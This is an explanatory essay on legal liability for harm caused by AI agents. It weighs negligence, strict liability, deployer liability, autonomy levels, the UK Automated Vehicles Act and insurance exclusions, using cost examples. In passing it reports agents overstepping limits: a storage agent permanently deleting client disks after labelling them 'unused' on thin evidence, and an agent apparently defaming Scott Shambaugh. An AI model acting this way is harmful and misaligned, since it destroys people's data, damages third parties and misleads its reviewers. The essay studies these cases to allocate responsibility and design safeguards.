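Many economists and lawyers think a loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost, a party the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the *cheapest cost avoider*. If that party has to pay for accidents, it has a reason to prevent the ones worth preventing. A reviewer can read more carefully, but companies usually decide whether to add a backup, delay a deletion or cap an agent's spending.

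### Pricing the precautions

The Learned Hand formula applies similar reasoning to carelessness, weighing the burden of a precaution against the expected harm it avoids. It comes from a 1947 ruling by the American judge Learned Hand on a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while its caretaker was ashore. Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone on board during working hours.

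Suppose a mistaken deletion costs $100,000, and one in every 10,000 of an agent's deletions is mistaken. The expected loss is $10 per deletion. A review costs $1 of an employee's time and saves $1.40 if it catches 14% of the mistakes, roughly the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. A recoverable-delete feature, which keeps deleted files for a month, costs $0.50 per deletion and saves $9 by preventing 90% of the losses.

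Both precautions save more than they cost, so omitting either is careless under the formula. But the net gain is 40 cents for the review and $8.50 for the feature. The reviewer controls only the review, while the developer, the cloud host or the firm decides whether to include the feature.

Making deletions recoverable also makes review less worthwhile. Once the expected loss is down to $1, a review that costs $1 and catches 14% of the remaining mistakes saves only 14 cents, so a reviewer who skimmed would no longer be careless. A company that leaves out the recovery feature therefore creates the need for the review, and may then blame someone for skipping it.

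Suppose that only the reviewer knows which files matter. The reviewer manages the client's account and would recognise the archive's name, while the client would not notice the files were missing until months later, long after the recovery period had ended. The review might then catch 80% of the mistakes, and the feature might prevent only 5% of the losses.

| Precaution | Cost per deletion | Saving in the first case | Saving when only the reviewer knows |
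|---|---|---|---|
| Review | $1.00 | $1.40 | $8.00 |
| Recoverable delete | $0.50 | $9.00 | $0.50 |

The review is now a much better precaution than the feature, which only breaks even. That alone does not justify making the employee pay, because the firm decides whether requests go to the account manager or to whoever is free, and how much time that person gets. The developer decides whether the screen shows the client's name. But if the reviewer is a consumer protecting their own photographs, it makes sense for them to bear part of the loss, provided the request named the folder.

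The figures are invented, and a court would rarely have good ones. It would also judge them after a disaster, when any missing precaution seems obvious. Htin thinks this hindsight problem is worse for AI because even developers often cannot explain how a failure happened.

### The case for making the deployer pay

Schneier proposes treating agents as acting for whoever deploys them, which would make claims easier for injured outsiders. The client already knows the storage firm and would not have to find out which of several software companies built the part that failed. The firm also chose the agent, let it delete clients' disks and kept the savings. Having to pay for mistakes would give it a reason to restrict the agent's access and send approval requests to someone who can judge them.

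The main objection is that the deployer cannot repair a product it did not build. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, points out that businesses further down the supply chain often carry an unfair share of the legal burden because they have less bargaining power. If the deployer pays for everything, the developer has little reason to spend 50 cents to make each deletion recoverable.

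Competition could provide that reason. A firm that expects to save $9 per deletion should be willing to pay more for an agent with the feature. But it has to know how often each product makes mistakes, and a small business comparing sales pages usually doesn't.

The objection is stronger against leaving the whole loss with the deployer permanently than against making the deployer pay the client first and then letting the deployer recover a share from the developer. For this second arrangement to work, lawmakers would have to stop developers from capping the deployer's claim at a year's fees.

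### The case for strict liability on developers

A strictly liable developer would itself compare the 50-cent feature with the $9 saving, without a judge needing to know either figure. The developer also learns from failures across all its customers, while each customer sees only its own.

Strict liability would also cover accidents that happen even though nobody was careless. In the first version of the example, 10% of the losses remain after deletion is made recoverable. If everyone has taken every precaution worth taking, the client bears those losses under a negligence rule, whereas strict liability moves them to the company that profits from selling the agent. Yao cites the legal scholar David Vladeck, who argues that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate harm from highly autonomous systems.

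Htin objects that strict liability would act as a tax on innovation, because developers would pay for unusual accidents they could not foresee, and that it could stifle open-source development. He also thinks it suits static products better than AI models, which change after release. Under negligence, a developer would have a continuing duty to fix newly discovered problems, much as a carmaker has to recall cars.

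Htin adds that courts have tended to impose strict liability on new technologies and then move towards negligence as people come to understand the risks. This pattern seems to support strict liability for agents rather than count against it, because agents are new and their risks are still poorly understood.

A better objection is that if the developer always pays in full, the storage firm has less reason to keep backups or to ask the account manager. When only the reviewer knows which files matter, the developer would pay for mistakes that the firm could have prevented more cheaply. The law can reduce this problem by letting the developer claim a contribution from a careless deployer after paying the victim. The EU's Product Liability Directive already works this way for the losses it covers.

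### Tschider's humans outside the loop

In *Humans Outside the Loop*, the law professor Charlotte Tschider (2024) argues that the law should focus on the people who design, train and test an AI system. They are "outside the loop" because they work before or after a particular decision, unlike a reviewer who approves a deletion.

Tschider objects that companies can use the person in the loop as a liability shield. A manual or contract gives that person supervisory tasks, and when the system fails, the company points to the tasks left undone. In one of Tschider's examples, a factory licenses software for its robots and agrees to cover any claims arising from its staff's failure to perform tasks in the manual. If the manual requires constant supervision, almost any accident will involve some lapse.

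Tschider proposes that courts refuse to enforce terms that shift liability for AI onto an individual, because individuals rarely know enough to accept the risk. Tschider also proposes a federal statute that would presume nobody is available to supervise the system. Developers could rely on human review only after showing that they had designed for it and prepared the reviewer. They would have to keep design documents, including rejected designs, for at least ten years, and could not use legal privilege to withhold their decisions about known risks.

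An injured person could sue for a defective design without specifying a better one in as much detail as courts now often require. A developer could still defend itself by showing that it had met the required standards of design and testing, so this is not strict liability.

Businesses that license AI would have to assess it before use, and would be liable for the risks they knew about and accepted. A business that made no assessment would accept all the risks. Consumers would be liable only for reckless or intentional conduct, such as continuing to use a self-driving car that had shown serious faults for some time.

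These rules would protect the storage employee well. The developer could count the approval step as a safeguard only if it had designed the request so that a person could spot a mistake, and "Remove unused volumes" would be hard to defend. The firm would get less protection because it is a business, and it would bear the risk if it had bought the agent without assessing it.

Tschider's rule for consumers is the most debatable part. Sometimes a consumer is the only person who knows that a folder holds the sole copy of somebody else's work. If they carelessly approve its deletion after a clear warning, they would owe nothing under this rule, even though they could easily have prevented the loss. A stricter rule would excuse consumers only when the approval request did not give them a fair chance to notice the danger.

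Congress also shows little sign of creating the new agency Tschider wants. Tschider concedes that the regulatory part of the proposal may be politically impossible, but suggests that courts could still treat all AI as a product and require injured people to prove less.

### No duty without the capacity

In the digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Htin starts from the same problem, that a duty to oversee a system presumes the person can oversee it.

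Htin derives duties for companies from this. The deployer would have to design the reviewer's job around what people can do. That might mean having reviewers record their own reasoning before they see the system's answer, and training them on its failures as well as its normal operation. American railway regulators already require staff to learn the limits of automatic train control so that they don't rely on it too heavily.

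Htin proposes presuming that a developer was negligent whenever its AI system causes harm that nobody can explain. The developer could rebut this presumption by proving that it had followed a recognised standard, such as the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers and deployers would have to monitor the system after release and report failures. Serious failures and near misses would go into a central database, and once a type of failure appeared there often enough, no company could claim not to know about it.

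The presumption would help the client, who cannot inspect the agent, but it is too easy to rebut. General risk management standards mostly cover how a company identifies, documents and manages risks. A developer could follow every step, keep excellent records and still sell an agent that permanently deletes disks on the basis of three words. Compliance should count in the developer's favour, but a court should still ask about the 50-cent feature.

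The argument about capacity also justifies excusing only a reviewer who could not have caught the error. The storage employee had a link that listed the volumes by name, but whether that was a fair opportunity to catch the error depends on how many such links a person can open in the time available.

### Liability that follows autonomy

Interface would tie liability to how much control the user has. Its paper sorts agents into five levels by how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and what they can access. The user bears most of the liability at levels 1 and 2, where an agent does narrow tasks under close supervision. The developer bears much more of it at level 5, where an agent pursues open-ended goals with little human involvement.

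Responsibility is less settled at the middle levels. In the paper's summary, it starts to move towards developers at level 3, but the main text still groups level 3 with the agents whose users are in charge. Interface suggests that strict liability might suit level 5, and might also suit level 4 if checks such as approval of plans and transactions had not reduced the risk enough.

This approach rightly avoids treating a spelling corrector like an agent that runs a company's servers. Interface also expects it to encourage better controls, because a developer could reduce its liability by selling a level 3 or 4 agent with approval steps instead of a level 5 agent without them.

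That incentive is also its biggest weakness. Adding an approve button would lower the agent's level and move liability towards the user, even if users catch only 14% of the mistakes. The storage agent asked permission for every deletion, so on paper its users had a great deal of control. Interface says that developers should also provide safeguards for when oversight falls short, and courts would have to take that condition seriously. A sensible version would measure how much control people actually manage to exercise.

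Researchers do not yet have a good way to measure autonomy, as Interface acknowledges. The same product can also operate at different levels of autonomy within a few hours, depending on its settings and permissions.

### Yao's "Reasonable Agent"

Yao would judge the developer by whether its product has particular safeguards. Under the proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard, a developer has four duties.

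1. **Confirmation.** Before an action that is irreversible, affects outsiders, involves significant money or has legal consequences, the agent must describe the action and get explicit approval.
2. **Transparency.** When someone may rely on the agent's recommendation, it must show its sources and how uncertain it is.
3. **Checking back.** During long or sensitive tasks, the product must check that the agent is still pursuing what the user asked for. It could do this by renewing permissions, limiting the number of tool calls or using a separate program to evaluate the work.
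4. **Logging.** The company that controls the records must keep tamper-evident logs of instructions, actions and approvals.

The storage agent would meet the confirmation duty only if three words counted as a description of what it was about to do. It would probably fall short on transparency, because it used the label "unused" without disclosing that it had only found no recent access. The developer could therefore be at fault despite including an approval step.

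Yao notes that coding products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already ask for approval of technically risky operations, such as running commands or using the network. These operations are not always the legally risky ones. An ordinary-looking network request might send a binding acceptance to a supplier, while a command that looks alarming might only delete unneeded temporary files.

It is harder to decide who should bear the loss when the user has switched the agent to autonomous mode. Yao would treat the switch as a separate decision, recorded in the log. An informed, specific and proportionate waiver could count against the user, but it would not cover everything the agent did afterwards. Someone who lets an agent "send replies autonomously" has not agreed to let it invent and publish damaging claims about a third party. The product would still be defective unless it had narrow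 permissions, clear warnings or a fresh check before that point.

This is a reasonable compromise, though many waivers would probably not satisfy it. A person who clicks "don't ask again" after the fiftieth trivial request has decided to stop the interruptions, and may not have thought about client archives at all.

Yao considers it an advantage that judges can check for these features without understanding machine learning, by inspecting the code to see whether a confirmation step exists. But they can't tell much from its existence about whether people catch errors with it. Yao accepts that users may get used to confirmations and that displays of uncertainty may overload them, and calls for experiments. The standard would be much stronger if developers also had to test their approval steps on people and disclose the results.

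### A British law that protects the person in the seat

The UK has enacted a version of this shift for self-driving cars. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the legal role of "user-in-charge" for a person who sits in an authorised vehicle while it drives itself and could take control but has not. That person commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven, so they are not guilty if it runs a red light.

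The protection does not cover offences relating to the driver's own condition or qualifications, unpaid tolls, or illegal parking when the person leaves the car. People also lose it if they deliberately tamper with the equipment to use the self-driving feature where it isn't authorised. It is a separate offence to use a car when a careful user would obviously have recognised its condition as dangerous. The act therefore holds some careless users responsible without requiring anyone to supervise the driving constantly.

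Under Part 1 of the act, a vehicle qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. If it needs a person to take over, the rules must aim to ensure that the person can perceive the demand and has enough time to respond, and that the car drives safely in the meantime. The car must also cope safely if nobody responds. Someone who ignores the demand can lose their protection when the time runs out, but keeps it if the offence results from the car's failure to cope.

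An approval step reverses part of this problem. If a reviewer ignores a request, the agent normally waits, which is safe, but the reviewer may answer too quickly. A comparable rule for agents would therefore have to ensure that the request contains enough information for a sound decision and that a wrong answer does not immediately become permanent.

Removing the user's offence does not by itself convict the company, so Interface oversimplifies when it says that the act makes the manufacturer or software developer directly liable for the offences. Each authorised vehicle must have a company responsible for keeping it safe and legal, and the government can suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle breaks traffic law. These rules cover offences and regulation, while an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation. It generally makes the insurer compensate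 people injured by a car that was driving itself, and lets the insurer recover the money from whoever was responsible.

Nobody has benefited from the new protection yet, because it applies only to authorised vehicles and the government cannot authorise any until a statement of safety principles takes effect. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, published in October 2026, Parliament still has to approve that statement, and a further consultation on the wider rules is due around the turn of the year. The government aims to put the full act into effect in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*.

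Some of the act already applies. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that a permit scheme for self-driving taxis and buses started on 15 May 2026. From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a car to British users as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has recognised it as self-driving. A similar rule for AI agents might stop a company from advertising a product as autonomous and then telling a court that the customer was supposed to check everything.

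Agents differ from cars mainly in authorisation. A person who buys an authorised car can rely on the government's judgment that it is safe. No regulator gives general-purpose agents such approval, so Interface thinks users should have a larger duty to choose carefully. Otherwise, people might deploy the most autonomous agents they could find, believing somebody else would pay.

### Would liability deter useful agents?

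Strict liability can leave room for useful products, although companies often warn that liability will stop them from releasing any. In the first version of the storage example, a strictly liable developer that made deletions recoverable would pay $1.50 per deletion, with 50 cents going to the feature and $1 to remaining losses. If the agent is worth more than that to customers, the developer can raise the price and keep selling it; otherwise, the agent does more harm than good.

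This answer works less well for volunteers who give software away, since they have no price to raise. It also depends on courts getting the damages about right. A developer that fears an occasional enormous verdict may drop a product whose benefits exceed its expected harm.

The legal scholar Ryan Abbott, as summarised by Tschider, worries that if courts judge people by negligence but machines by strict liability, companies may keep using people even where machines are safer. He would therefore apply the negligence standard to an AI system that replaces a person. In the storage firm's case, a court would compare the agent with an employee who deletes disks by hand and sometimes picks the wrong one. Interface finds little conclusive evidence on whether stricter liability reduces innovation, and notes that it might encourage more work on safety features.

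### When the responsible company cannot pay

Even a perfect liability rule does little if the liable company can't pay. Suppose the developer is a start-up with assets of $20,000. It can lose no more than that, so a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying $100,000 worth of files has an expected cost to the company of $2 per deletion, not $10. It would still add the 50-cent feature, but it would reject a $3 precaution that prevented $9 of expected harm, because the precaution would save the company only $1.80.

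Tschider warns against exempting small companies, partly because start-ups build many AI products and may go out of business while the harm persists. Joint liability helps if another defendant is solvent. The British act is meant to ensure that companies responsible for self-driving vehicles have good financial standing. Yao suggests mandatory insurance or no-fault compensation funds for losses that defendants cannot cover.

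### Insurance and the new exclusions

Insurance can pay the client even when the firm or the developer cannot. Insurers can also reward precautions with lower premiums. If the storage firm's agent makes 1,000 deletions a year, the expected loss is $10,000. Making deletions recoverable would cost $500 and reduce that loss by $9,000, so an insurer could offer a discount far larger than the cost. Reviewing every request would cost $1,000 and save $1,400. An insurer that handled many such claims would also learn which safeguards worked.

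A fully insured firm might become careless because someone else pays for its mistakes. Insurers usually limit this by making the customer pay the first part of each loss, or by charging more after a claim. Yao would have insurers charge less for agents that meet the Reasonable Agent standard.

In January 2026, however, American insurers gained an easier way to avoid the risk. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many insurers use. It introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability policies, the basic cover that businesses buy against claims by outsiders. Insurers had asked for tools to deal with the emerging risk, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from the Big "I", the trade association for independent insurance agents.

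The trade press published Verisk's descriptions of the forms in July. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Carrier Management (2026) describes two narrower forms. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, a category that typically includes defamation. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage under the separate cover for products and completed work.

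These forms do not change a policy unless the insurer adds them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that more and more insurers were filing with state regulators to use them. The filings do not show how many businesses have lost cover.

The exclusions may make little difference to the storage firm. Standard general liability policies have for years not counted electronic data as tangible property, so the firm probably had no cover for the client's files anyway. It would have to claim on a cyber policy or on professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in a business's services. The exclusions matter more to the operator of an agent like the one that attacked Scott Shambaugh, because a general policy might otherwise have covered defamation.

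It is also unclear how the wording applies to actions. The Big "I" describes generative AI as technology that creates new content, such as text, images or code. If an agent deleted a disk, the insurer would argue that the agent's language model generated the command. The policyholder would reply that the deletion caused the harm, not the command itself. American courts generally interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer, so the policyholder would have a reasonable case.

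The law firm Fenwick compares these exclusions with the history of cyber insurance. General policies once left it unclear whether they covered hacking losses. Insurers then excluded such losses and later sold separate cyber policies. AI cover may develop the same way. Yao notes that the insurer HSB, part of Munich Re, announced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026.

Interface recommends an arrangement like the one for self-driving cars, in which an insurer pays the victim promptly and then claims the money back from whoever was responsible. The storage firm's client would get its $100,000 while the insurers argued about the employee's click. British drivers have to buy motor insurance, but no general rule in the UK, the EU or the United States makes a business insure its AI agents. A government that wanted to require such cover would first have to make sure that insurers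 were willing to sell it.
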